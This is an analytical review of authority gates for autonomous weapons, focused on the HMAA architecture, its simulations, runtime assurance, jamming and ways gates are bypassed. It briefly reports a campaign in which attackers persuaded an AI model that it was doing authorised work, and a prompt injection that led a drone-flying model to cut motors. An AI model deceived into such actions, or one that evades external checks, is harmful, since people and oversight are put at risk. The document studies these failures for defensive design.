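HMAA is therefore best understood as a general method for scoring authority, which somebody would have to connect to a weapon. Nothing in these documents shows that A3 permits firing and the lower levels forbid it. A3 requires no operator input, so a weapon that A3 left free to choose its targets and fire would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

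Oktenli comes closest to a rule for weapons in the August article for the Modern War Institute, which gives separate conditions for navigating and engaging. The article doesn't connect these to A3, A2 or any other HMAA level. It also doesn't call for a general weapons lockout in poor conditions. The aircraft might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors support the identification, while other kinds would need fresh confirmation from outside. This scheme is more flexible than a four-level scale but harder to test.

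### The simulated results

For the aircraft version, Oktenli ran 250 simulations in a web browser, across five scenarios that included false GPS signals, loss of the radio link, conflicting sensor readings and several failures at once. The software detected the collapse of trust and changed the authority level within a fraction of a second. Those times come from the simulation's clock, so they show little about how fast a real flight computer would react. The summary does not include a rate of unsafe actions for the aircraft.

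The comparison with other methods comes from a separate set of 350 runs over seven scenarios. According to *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), the rover project's technical report, these runs tested the rover's software. The results are in the DARPA abstract.

| Method | How it works | Unsafe-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| HMAA with SATA | Authority falls in steps as sensor trust falls | 3.4% |
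| Simplex switching | A simple backup controller takes over when the main one leaves safe limits | 18.7% |
| Binary threshold | Full autonomy above one cut-off, none below it | 42.3% |

On these figures, HMAA's rate is less than a fifth of Simplex's and about a twelfth of the binary threshold's. Simplex is the stronger baseline because it is an established form of runtime assurance from the 1990s. The binary threshold is a weak baseline, although Oktenli argues that systems in service today are still essentially binary.

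It isn't clear what the percentages measure. The 18.7% can't be a share of the 350 runs, since 65 runs would be 18.6% and 66 would be 18.9%. It is more likely a share of individual commands or an average across runs. Either would be a reasonable measure, but 3.4% doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong in 12 of the 350 runs.

Some of the related designs did better. The self-driving car version took no unsafe actions in 1,200 simulated runs, 100 for each of 12 kinds of attack. The counter-drone version never raised its authority wrongly in 300 runs. Failures are still possible after a clean record, so the counter-drone paper rightly reports an upper bound on the failure rate. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of runs, which gives a true failure rate of up to about 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.25% after 1,200. These bounds apply only to situations like the simulated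 ones. Oktenli wrote both the gate and the published simulations, and an enemy would not be limited to the attacks Oktenli simulated.

### What counts as an unsafe action

The DARPA abstract defines an unsafe action as any command to the motors or steering that exceeds "the speed or turn-rate envelope for the current authority level." This definition is for a planned experiment with the physical rover. The abstract gives no separate definition for the simulations, so they presumably used the same one.

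By this definition, whether a machine acted safely depends only on whether it stayed within the limits the gate set, not on whether those limits were right. A rover at A2 that drives at 60% of full speed has acted unsafely even if the road is empty, while a rover at A3 that drives into a wall at full speed has not.

The definition also makes the comparison with the other two methods harder to interpret. A binary threshold has no half-speed level, and the abstract doesn't specify whether Oktenli judged it by HMAA's levels or by its own single limit. If Oktenli used HMAA's levels, the threshold was counted as breaking limits it didn't have, and much of its 42.3% may come from driving at full speed when HMAA would have slowed down. If Oktenli used the threshold's own limit, the comparison is fairer but mostly shows how well each program enforces its own rules.

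The problem is more serious for weapons. If a gate allows an aircraft to fire at the top authority level, and the aircraft shoots down an airliner while its own sensors are working perfectly, the launch would count as safe under this kind of measure. A useful test of a weapons gate would have to start from what each target really was, then count the wrongful shots the gate allowed and the lawful ones it blocked.

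The second count matters because a gate that kept the rover at A0, with its motors off, for the whole test would get a perfect safety score. The rover page lists mission success as a measure, but the abstract reports unsafe-action rates without success rates, so readers can't tell how much HMAA reduced the rover's useful work to reach 3.4%.

### The model check

Oktenli also tested the design's logic with TLC, a model checker. A model checker is a program that examines every state a simplified model can reach and flags any that break a rule. TLC covered 48,751 states and checked eight safety properties, and Oktenli reports that the design passed. A separate check of the sensor-trust module covered 18,892 states.

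This is stronger evidence than simulation for questions of pure logic. If one of the properties is that authority never jumps from the bottom level straight to the top, TLC can rule out such a jump in the model, whereas 350 simulation runs might never produce one even if it were possible. But sensor trust can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite model can include only a limited set of those values. The check also covers only the model, not the code running on an aircraft. It doesn't test whether the trust score is accurate, so a gate that follows all eight rules will still grant full authority if wrong sensor readings receive a high score.

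The March report listed formal proof as future work, so the model check looks like real progress on the original design.

### The rover runs

Oktenli proposed to DARPA 75 runs with a physical rover that costs $484 in parts, with 15 runs in each of five scenarios: a blocked ultrasonic sensor, a phantom obstacle, a drifting motion sensor, a disrupted radio link and a combined attack. The proposal makes three predictions and states what results would refute them.

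The first prediction is that trust scores fall as Oktenli introduces sensor faults. This is the most basic of the three, because the formula is useless if τ doesn't follow the faults, and real sensors are noisy in ways that the simulation may not reproduce. The second is that HMAA produces fewer unsafe actions than a binary threshold given the same sensor data. The third is that the rover's unsafe-action rate is no more than three times the simulated rate of 3.4%, so a physical rate as high as 10.2% would pass.

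If the physical rate were more than one and a half times the simulated rate, Oktenli would try to trace the gap to unrealistic sensor noise in the simulation, irregular timing in the computer, or motors that respond late. That analysis would be useful to other researchers even if HMAA performed badly.

There is no public sign that the runs have taken place. The DARPA abstract describes the rover as operational, but the technical report of 21 March says that it was still being assembled and that hardware results would appear in version 2.0. That version does not seem to have been released by early December. Even 75 flawless runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 4%, and they would test a small, unarmed wheeled robot.

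### High sensor trust is not human approval

If HMAA worked as intended and an air force used it to lock a missile whenever sensor trust was low, it would prevent some terrible mistakes. But it would not involve a person in the decision to fire, whereas a lock that also required the pilot's approval would.

| Sensor trust | Has the pilot approved the shot? | Lock that checks trust only | Lock that checks trust and approval |
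|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Locked | Locked |
| Low | Yes | Locked | Locked |
| High | Yes | Open | Open |
| High | No | Open | Locked |

The two locks differ only in the last row, where the sensors are working and nobody has approved anything, which is the normal condition of a healthy aircraft in clear weather. A lock that checks only trust prevents the software from firing the missile during jamming but lets it fire without approval for the rest of the flight.

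A high trust score also cannot replace the missing approval. Several sensors may agree that there is a truck on a road, which is good evidence that the truck is there. But their agreement doesn't show whether it carries soldiers or families, or whether destroying it is worth the harm to people nearby. A high rating for operator quality describes the person at the controls and does not record that person's decision about this shot. If a better operator raises the score, having a good pilot could even make it easier for the software to act without approval.

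Oktenli recognises the distinction in the June article for the Modern War Institute, where the rule that a person must authorise irreversible strikes sets human involvement by the stakes of the action "rather than by a single global switch." HMAA's score, A, is close to such a switch because none of its four inputs measures what a particular action would do to its target. The same value of A would apply to taking another photograph and launching a missile, so the requirement for a person to approve the launch has to come from a separate rule.

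At A1, one of the lower levels, the rover needs its operator's supervision for anything beyond a safe hold. If the same rule governed a weapon, it would involve a person in the decision to fire when the sensors were least reliable, and that person might have no other view of the target. Locking the weapon and referring the shot to a human are both cautious responses to bad data, but only locking it prevents someone from approving an attack based on that data.

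A defender of HMAA could reasonably answer that the score was never meant to replace the pilot's approval. An air force could require that approval for every shot at every level and use the score only to remove permissions. A person would then still be part of each decision to fire, and HMAA would have the narrower job of blocking an approved shot if the sensors behind the approval had since become unreliable.

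## How permission is enforced, withdrawn and restored

Something on the aircraft has to block commands that lack permission, because a pilot's approval or an authority score does not block anything by itself. Permission also changes during a flight as sensors fail and recover and radio links drop and return. Burak Oktenli's June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute proposes rules for blocking commands, and the August article proposes rules for withdrawing and restoring permission. Neither article reports an experiment, but engineers have used simpler versions of the same mechanism on aircraft for years, and researchers have recently simulated parts of it.

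### What happens to a command

On a gated aircraft, a command from the mission software is a request. On the imagined patrol, the gate checked only whether the pilot had approved the request or the permissions loaded before take-off covered it. A gate can also check whether an approval has expired and whether any conditions on it still hold, for example that the aircraft's sensors are working properly.

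With these extra checks, handing over a request and holding it become separate actions, whereas on the patrol they were the same. If only the approval is missing, the gate hands the request over to the pilot. If another condition has failed but may soon be met again, such as having a reliable position fix, the gate can hold the request for a limited time. It aborts if that time runs out or if the request breaks a rule that nobody on the flight can waive.

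Commands from people can go through the same process. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) treats an operator's speech, gestures and button presses as requests, because people misjudge distances and get distracted. The software interprets the instruction, rates its confidence in the interpretation, and checks the manoeuvre against the terrain, nearby drones and limits on speed and distance. It keeps checking while the drone moves. If the operator sends the drone towards a hillside, the software shortens the move until it is safe, or refuses the command if no safe version exists. The system has so far been tested only in a laboratory, with a simple simulated drone.

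Two parts of that process don't carry over to weapons. The gate can substitute a shorter move that may still be useful, but a missile launch has no smaller version. A drone can also stop partway through a move when a check fails, but a missile usually can't be recalled once it has left the aircraft, so nearly all the checking has to happen before release.

### Enforcement outside the AI

The first rule in the June article is that permission must be enforced outside the AI. In support, Oktenli cites a cyber campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work against about thirty organisations. Persuading the AI would not get an attacker past a gate that ignores the AI's reasoning and checks only for a valid permission. To secure the gate further, Oktenli would anchor it in hardware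 that the AI doesn't control.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, let language models fly simulated drones through a server that treats the model as an untrusted commander. In 110 trials, they told a model to fly to a point far outside the permitted area. The models declined 48 times, and the server's geofence, a virtual boundary outside the models' control, blocked the other 62 attempts. Another safeguard relied on the model's own judgment and asked it to confirm before any dangerous command. This safeguard failed when the researchers planted a malicious instruction in one model's input, and the model confirmed and cut the motors.

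*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of where a veto is enforced. A safety board on each drone checked every movement command and could veto it. In one arrangement, the drone's control software was supposed to obey the veto. In the other, a separate gate between that software and the autopilot enforced it. The researchers then substituted compromised control software that steered a drone at a building. The drone hit the building in all ten runs without the separate gate and in none of the ten runs with it.

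Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 28%. The simulation ran entirely on one computer, so it couldn't show whether a physically separate gate would survive an attack on the whole machine. But both arrangements used the same board with the same rules, so the difference between them is hard to explain by anything except the gate.

Some real weapons may have no such gate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says certain weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone." Orders and training then require an operator to select the target, but the machine may not enforce this rule.

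### Inaction as the default

Oktenli's second rule is the default that the patrol used, under which the gate refuses a release if approval doesn't arrive in time. The default has to differ by function, because a missile does nothing while it stays on the aircraft, but a jet that stops responding to commands will crash. The weapon should stay locked while the flight software keeps flying. A gate that required approval for everything would sometimes block a command needed to save the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke's server makes a similar distinction. When its information about the drone is out of date, it refuses commands that would start the drone moving or add energy, but it still accepts commands to land or return.

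Defaulting to inaction can also cause problems when the gate malfunctions. In one test, Borghoff and colleagues disrupted the safety board's timekeeping so that it could not determine the age of its sensor readings. The board vetoed every command, and a healthy vehicle stayed grounded for the whole run. In combat, a crewed jet might be relying on that vehicle for protection. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make a related point about commercial AI models that become unavailable to a military. A system that shuts down may be safer than one that keeps running, but it is brittle if nothing can replace it.

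### Stricter approval for graver actions

Under Oktenli's third rule, the gradient that the patrol followed, a strike needs a person's authorisation but gathering more sensor data doesn't. Oktenli would also involve a person whenever trust in the inputs drops or the software's proposed action doesn't match its own assessment of the situation.

The June article also points out that autonomous systems work in small steps, and that a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. A gate that checks each command in isolation can't detect this. Grading actions by their stakes solves only part of the problem. A person must approve the last step, the strike, but the earlier steps, such as following and labelling the target, pass without approval, as they did on the patrol. Oktenli doesn't explain how a gate would recognise a dangerous sequence before it reached the strike.

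### Simplex and runtime assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto GCAS as its main example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller, in this case the pilot, when the controller is about to leave safe limits.

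The classic design is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and its first aerospace use to Lui Sha in 2001. Sha summed up the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. Engineers can fully verify the backup controller but not the main one. They can replace the main controller without verifying the monitor again, which would suit an aircraft whose mission software changes every few weeks. Oktenli used Simplex as a baseline for HMAA. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, bases its protection for machine-learning systems on Simplex.

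ASTM, an international standards body, first published a standard for this approach in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It allows a human to be either the complex function that the monitor restrains or the backup that takes over.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on that edition, describe its main parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch hands control to a recovery function. All of these must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The complex function may operate only in conditions where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe.

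This would be a demanding test for a weapons gate. Recovery is easier than on an F-16, because the gate only has to keep the weapon locked, but detection is much harder, because the monitor would have to recognise every way the mission software could choose a wrong target.

Auto GCAS also shows how much a safeguard depends on its users. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions only third, and pilots can switch it off. A weapons gate can't copy all of this, because it would offer little protection if the operator could remove it whenever it got in the way.

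### What a monitor can and cannot check

Monitors work well with quantities that sensors can measure and engineers can set limits on, such as speed, altitude, flight time and area. Hobbs and colleagues express each limit as an inequality. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the distance between them in metres, minus 30, must never be negative.

Being inside the limit at a given moment isn't enough, however. A vehicle moving towards a wall at speed v, with maximum braking a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If d is the distance left, the vehicle is safe only while

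v² ≤ 2ad

A drone flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres away, no command can prevent the crash, so the safety monitor has to intervene earlier. The same reasoning applies to a geofence, except that a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and needs another safe fallback, such as flying in circles.

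Nobody can write a comparable inequality for a lawful target, because sensors don't measure whether an attack is worth the harm to civilians, and informed people can disagree about that. A monitor can check related facts, such as whether the target is inside the approved area, far enough from every listed hospital, and approved by the pilot. An unlawful attack could pass all three checks if a nearby hospital was missing from the list or the pilot had mistaken a bus for a troop carrier.

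*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, published in June 2026, describes existing monitors as focused on basic safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It adds checks on whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. Engineers can define all of these before the journey, but they can't specify in advance whether every possible attack would be lawful.

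Another limit is that false evidence can pass as real if it is consistent. When Borghoff and colleagues fed their simulated system matching false sensor reports, in every run it confirmed a threat that didn't exist. A mission followed only if the supervisor authorised it, so only the supervisor's refusal could prevent a response to the false threat.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

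The August article begins with a loitering munition inside an area where a commander has approved attacks. Its data link drops, its navigation becomes unreliable and its view of the target degrades, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one good position reading arrives, or the link returns briefly. If the software restores permission as soon as one measurement improves, the munition may be allowed to attack again on very little evidence.

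Oktenli proposes that authority should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Unlocking a weapon too early may kill the wrong people, which is usually worse than losing a chance to strike because the weapon stayed locked too long.

If sensor data is borderline, a weapon could switch rapidly between permission and refusal, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping." Part of the solution is hysteresis, where the present state depends on what happened before as well as on the current reading. For example, a thermostat that turned the heating on just below 20 degrees and off just above would keep switching as the temperature fluctuated. A thermostat with hysteresis might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, and leave it as it was in between.

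Oktenli wants the return of permission to require more than a gap between two thresholds. Good evidence might also have to last for some time or come from independent sources, or an operator might have to renew the permission. The right combination depends on the mission, because a short-range defence facing many incoming weapons can't wait as long as a loitering munition near civilians.

Runtime assurance can hand control back in two ways. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched system, the main controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a set time or a person's decision. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre only until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, which makes sense because the pilot should get the aircraft back quickly. Restoring full weapons permission is less urgent, so a latch that only a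 person can release seems a better fit, at least while the link to that person works.

Permission should also lapse when the evidence behind it changes. Under Oktenli's proposal, an approval would lapse if the target track, sensor data, navigation solution or software version changed before launch. A pilot's approval would therefore not carry over if one company's mission software replaced another's in flight.

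Borghoff and colleagues tested a version of this rule with time limits on evidence. A mission followed in every run where the supervisor authorised it within 10 seconds of the system first confirming the threat. Authorisation after 20 seconds never led to a mission, because the evidence had expired and approval couldn't revive it. This is the intended behaviour, but it means the supervisor has to decide before the evidence expires.

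Their simulation also exposed two practical problems. When the software combined several observations into a confirmed threat, it gave the result a new timestamp, so evidence about two seconds old could count as fresh. One authorisation could also launch repeated missions against the same target. In an early version, this sent two drones after one intruder, and they collided. A system that ties authorisation to evidence therefore also needs rules for how evidence ages and how many actions one authorisation covers.

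*From Emergence to Reversibility*, a November 2026 paper on groups of AI agents, proposes a similar rule. When a restriction ends, the agents can reuse trusted information, such as knowledge of routes, but should reject approvals issued before the restriction. The paper also warns that if a supervisor deliberately cuts a connection, automatic repair software may treat the cut as a fault and route around it, restoring the forbidden activity without anyone deciding to.

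Faster recovery reduces delay but risks restoring authority too early. *SCOPE-DT* (2026) compares recovery methods for AI agents that act through digital twins, which are software replicas of physical systems. Suspending everything never restored authority too early, but restored it an average of 29 seconds late. A method that tracked which parts depended on the faulty one was only about 4 seconds late, but it restored authority too early in about 0.9% of cases. The researchers generated these delays from a model of each method, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off better than they predict real performance. For a missile, 0.9% could easily be too high, and a 29-second delay could outlast the engagement.

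Recovery after a serious incident needs a slower process. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, starts with a period in which a person confirms every consequential output, followed by a supervised trial and then an audit of what went wrong. A system that has lost its authorisation altogether must also be recertified. This process would suit a type of aircraft grounded after an accident, but not a jet in the middle of a patrol. The proposal gives a good reason to publish the recovery steps in advance: operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have an incentive to hide problems.

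Pilots may switch off a safeguard that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

### When the radio link drops

If the aircraft loses its radio link, the pilot can't give new approvals, but the aircraft can keep flying and continue most of its other functions with its weapons locked.

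| Function | With the link down and the weapons locked |
|---|---|
| Stay airborne and avoid terrain | Continues, using onboard software |
| Follow the planned route or return | Continues if navigation is still reliable |
| Watch an area or follow a track | Continues with the sensors that still work |
| Relay data to other units | Continues only over links that still work |
| Release a weapon that needs new approval | Stops, because nobody can give the approval |

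Storing the mission plan somewhere other than with the distant commander helps a drone finish its flight if the commander is disconnected. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, a server held the plan and supervised the flight. The drone completed a flight of about 38 minutes, although the script that had started it was disconnected from the server for four minutes. This tested the loss of the commander but not of the aircraft's own radio.

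A target that the pilot approved just before the link dropped is a harder case. Under the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. That rule would not by itself stop an attack on a target the pilot had chosen. The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has since replaced the 2012 one. According to Oktenli, it tells designers that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within its set limits should end the engagement or seek further operator input. With the link down, such a weapon can only end the engagement.

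Under Oktenli's evidence rule, the earlier approval would remain valid only while the conditions it was based on still held. If contact with the pilot was one of those conditions, the approval would lapse as soon as the link was lost. Otherwise, the aircraft might still fire on an approval the pilot could no longer withdraw. When the link returned, the pilot would have to renew any lapsed approval, because restored contact only makes it possible to ask the pilot again.

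A loitering munition that can't land can keep flying with its warhead locked, but eventually it runs out of fuel and has to come down somewhere.

### Would jamming create a safe zone?

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows that poor data or a lost link locks the weapons can jam an area continuously and protect everything inside it. This matters because the US military is preparing to fight under such conditions. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A gate that locked every weapon when the link failed would disable autonomous weapons in the conditions that make them attractive.

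Oktenli replies that if permissions were left unchanged, the enemy's jamming would still degrade the aircraft's sensors and navigation, and the aircraft would be free to act on worse information. Oktenli wants commanders to decide before the mission which useful functions, such as scouting and relaying data, an aircraft keeps under interference. Oktenli's possible exception for targets that several onboard sensors identify could apply here too.

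Restricting what the aircraft may do during interference makes sense when the interference affects its sensors, because it then knows less about the target. The case is weaker when interference affects only the radio link. The aircraft's cameras and radar may still be working perfectly, but it has lost contact with the person who approves its shots. A strict gate would then block some shots that would have been correct. That may be the right choice, but the reason for it is the value of a human decision rather than the quality of the data.

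The non-lethal functions reduce the enemy's advantage without removing it, because an enemy column is much safer under a drone that can't fire. The drone's observations might help a crewed jet or artillery attack the column, but only if the drone can send them. If jamming has cut every link, the drone has to carry them home, and the column may have moved by then.

Permission to attack with onboard sensors alone would do the most to break up the safe zone, because the aircraft could fire without new human approval. If a pilot had already selected the target, a person would still have made the decision, though on older information. If the software chose the target from an approved category, the weapon would be acting autonomously under the Pentagon's definition, and keeping the gate useful would have meant giving up the human approval it was supposed to protect.

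Oktenli's reply justifies withdrawing permission when the sensors are unreliable, but it doesn't solve the problem of a lost link. When the link is lost, a commander has to accept either that the enemy gains some protection or that some attacks go ahead without fresh approval. The choice could reasonably differ between missions. A commander might let a truck escape near a town because nobody could confirm who was in it, and still allow a ship's defences to fire at an incoming missile without waiting for approval by radio.

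## How a gate can be bypassed or made irrelevant

An authority gate can work as its designers intended and still let through an attack it should have stopped. The information it checks may be false, or a series of commands may do harm even though each one was permitted. Commanders and programmers may have set the permissions too broadly. Some weapons attack by flying into their targets, so a weapons lock does little to stop them. Some forces have reportedly used weapons that attack without human approval, so there is no gate to bypass.

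### False information

Persuasion doesn't work on a gate outside the AI, but the gate still depends on the aircraft's instrument readings. Suppose the jet on the imagined patrol is over the neighbouring block, but a navigation error makes its computer place it inside the approved one. The gate will pass every command to fly and track there, even though it is working correctly. The error could come from deliberate enemy interference, a faulty instrument or an old map. The score in *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* is also vulnerable to bad data, since its four inputs are all measurements or estimates. A wrong input can raise the score as easily as lower it.

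Burak Oktenli's default towards inaction handles missing information much better than false information. The gate closes if the position signal disappears, because a condition then fails. But a wrong, plausible signal makes every condition appear to hold, so the gate stays open.

The usual safeguard is to compare sensors with one another. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), a study of civil air taxis, uses a simple version with three position sensors. The software rates a sensor as reliable if its reading is close to that of at least one other. This catches a single faulty sensor, but if two sensors had the same error, the software would rate both as reliable. When the software flags the sensor in use as unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it until the operator agrees to switch. The study leaves operators who answer late or never to future work, but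 these cases could matter most on a combat aircraft.

Oktenli's signed sensor records address a narrower problem, in which someone passes off an old reading as a new one. If nobody has tampered with the hardware, *SATA — Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring* puts the chance of this succeeding at no more than 2⁻¹²⁸, which is effectively zero. The signatures don't help against a decoy. Requiring a pilot to approve each shot adds another check, though the pilot may be looking at the same false picture.

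### Harm from permitted steps

Requiring a person to approve a strike doesn't reveal whether the steps leading to it form a dangerous sequence. Oktenli's June article for the Modern War Institute gives "move here, scan that, open this" as examples of these steps, and an autonomous system might make hundreds of such small decisions a minute. Oktenli calls for an enforcement layer that an after-action review can read. This would help investigators reconstruct the sequence, but only after the harm was done.

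The steps can also be spread across many machines. In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS brief, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon's directive focuses on autonomy in the munition, when much of it is now in higher-level software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and sequences fires across hundreds of platforms. *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports their view that this software already selects and engages targets "in the functional sense."

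A gate on one aircraft would receive only the result of this process, an order to strike a particular target with an approval attached. If the approval was valid, the gate would pass the order and log a strike that a human approved, even if software had found the target, ranked it above the others and picked the aircraft before any person looked.

In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy pointed to this year's war against Iran as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets. He told AFP that the Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. That is one every 86 seconds. A large staff working in parallel could perhaps examine that many properly, and the figure doesn't show how many of the targets software proposed. But a gate on each aircraft couldn't detect whether the staff had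 rushed the review.

Bondar and Mande's argument suggests that rules on human approval should also cover the command software. That would close part of the gap, but it would still be unclear how anyone would recognise a harmful pattern when each program and each gate handles only part of it.

### Permissions that people widen

A gate enforces a list of permissions that people can change. A commander may enlarge the approved area, add a type of target or let one approval cover more shots. The gate then passes commands that it used to hold, even though nobody has attacked it. The commander may have had good reasons for the change.

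Just Security described weapons that only doctrine and policy keep semi-autonomous. An order would be enough to make them autonomous, without any change to the machines.

On the night of 2 April 2026, the US lost an F-15E over Iran. Rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS uses the episode to argue that it makes economic and moral sense to pull people back from the fight, first to remote-control stations and "eventually onto the loop rather than in it." Moving people to remote stations protects aircrew, but it doesn't require moving them onto the loop, which removes the hold that makes a weapon wait for approval. A person at a remote station can still approve each shot while the link works.

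Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, expects some of the widening to come from commanders. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Mako warns that they may start to treat removing the human as a practical necessity and stop waiting for formal approval from their superiors.

Upgrades can have the same effect. Mako points out that military institutions write rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and then maintain it, whereas a software update or a new sensor can greatly expand what it does a week later. The standard version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, needs an operator and a radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the AI version has neither and uses a camera and an onboard computer to navigate, search for a target and make the final run. A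 rule written for "the Molniya" would therefore now cover two weapons with very different human roles. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says it is only a matter of time before the long-range Shahed gets the technology too.

Several safeguards address this, none of them completely:

- **Testing after every change.** This would catch some accidental widening. But *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found no specific standards for the continuous testing of autonomous weapons, and noted that nobody can test such software exhaustively.
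- **Approvals that lapse when the software changes.** Oktenli's version of this rule stops an old approval from carrying over into a new program. It doesn't help if whoever installs the update also loads wider permissions.
- **A minimum time to decide.** Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to time-critical defensive systems.
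- **Clearer doctrine.** Mako wants the Pentagon to spell out when humans may be taken out of the loop and when they may not. That would make unauthorised widening easier to recognise, but not prevent a bad decision by someone with the authority to make it.

The waiver in the five-second proposal is a weakness because it is available to the same commanders who Mako thinks will feel the most pressure to remove the human. The exclusion for defensive systems is easier to justify, since five seconds may be too long when a missile is approaching a ship, but somebody still has to decide which systems count as defensive.

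### When the flight path is the attack

Locking the weapons while the aircraft keeps flying works well for a drone that carries missiles, because the missiles are separate from the aircraft. A Bayraktar TB2 with locked missiles can circle above a truck and descend for a closer look while the missiles stay under its wings. A fault could make the aircraft crash into the truck, but it doesn't attack by crashing into targets.

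A loitering munition such as the Harop carries its warhead inside and attacks by flying into its target, so it has no separate weapon for a gate to withhold. Searching, turning towards a target and diving are all movements of the aircraft. If the gate treats them as ordinary flight, the software can carry out nearly the whole attack without approval, and a separate weapons lock can prevent only the detonation.

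Preventing the detonation helps, but much less than keeping a missile on a wing. An aircraft in a steep dive can kill someone without exploding, and whether its explosive stays inert depends on how well the fuze and warhead survive the crash. Asking a person for approval at this stage would also be nearly useless, because they would have only the last moments of the dive to answer.

So the gate has to cover the final approach as well. Oktenli's June article comes close to requiring this. Its example of a strike that a human must affirmatively authorise is a loitering munition attacking near protected civilian infrastructure, but it doesn't define where the strike begins. The August article has the same problem because it sets separate conditions for navigating and engaging. A munition that has lost permission to engage but may still navigate is safe only if the run towards the target counts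 as engaging.

That line is hard to draw from the commands alone. A turn towards a truck might be the start of an attack or a way to see the truck better, and a descent might be an attempt to get below cloud. It is often easier to limit where the munition may fly before a person approves, for example by keeping it inside a holding area well above the ground, because a simple monitor can check position and altitude. From that distance, though, the operator may have to approve the approach with a poorer picture of the target than a closer view would give.

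Permission can also be withdrawn too late to stop a munition from hitting the ground, because past a certain point in its dive it can't pull up in time. Withdrawing permission then might still disable the warhead or, on some designs, steer the munition slightly aside. The operator has only a short time to reverse an approval of the final approach, so giving that approval is very close to approving the strike.

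Navigation faults also matter more on loitering munitions. A jet with locked missiles may stray or crash if it navigates badly, but the missiles remain locked. A loitering munition with the same fault during an approved attack delivers its live warhead to the wrong place. Gating the approach can ensure that a person agreed to the attack, but not that the munition arrives where that person intended.

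### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies the magazine's source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

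Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters went to the front line near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no link to an operator. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two combatants died. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the trial.

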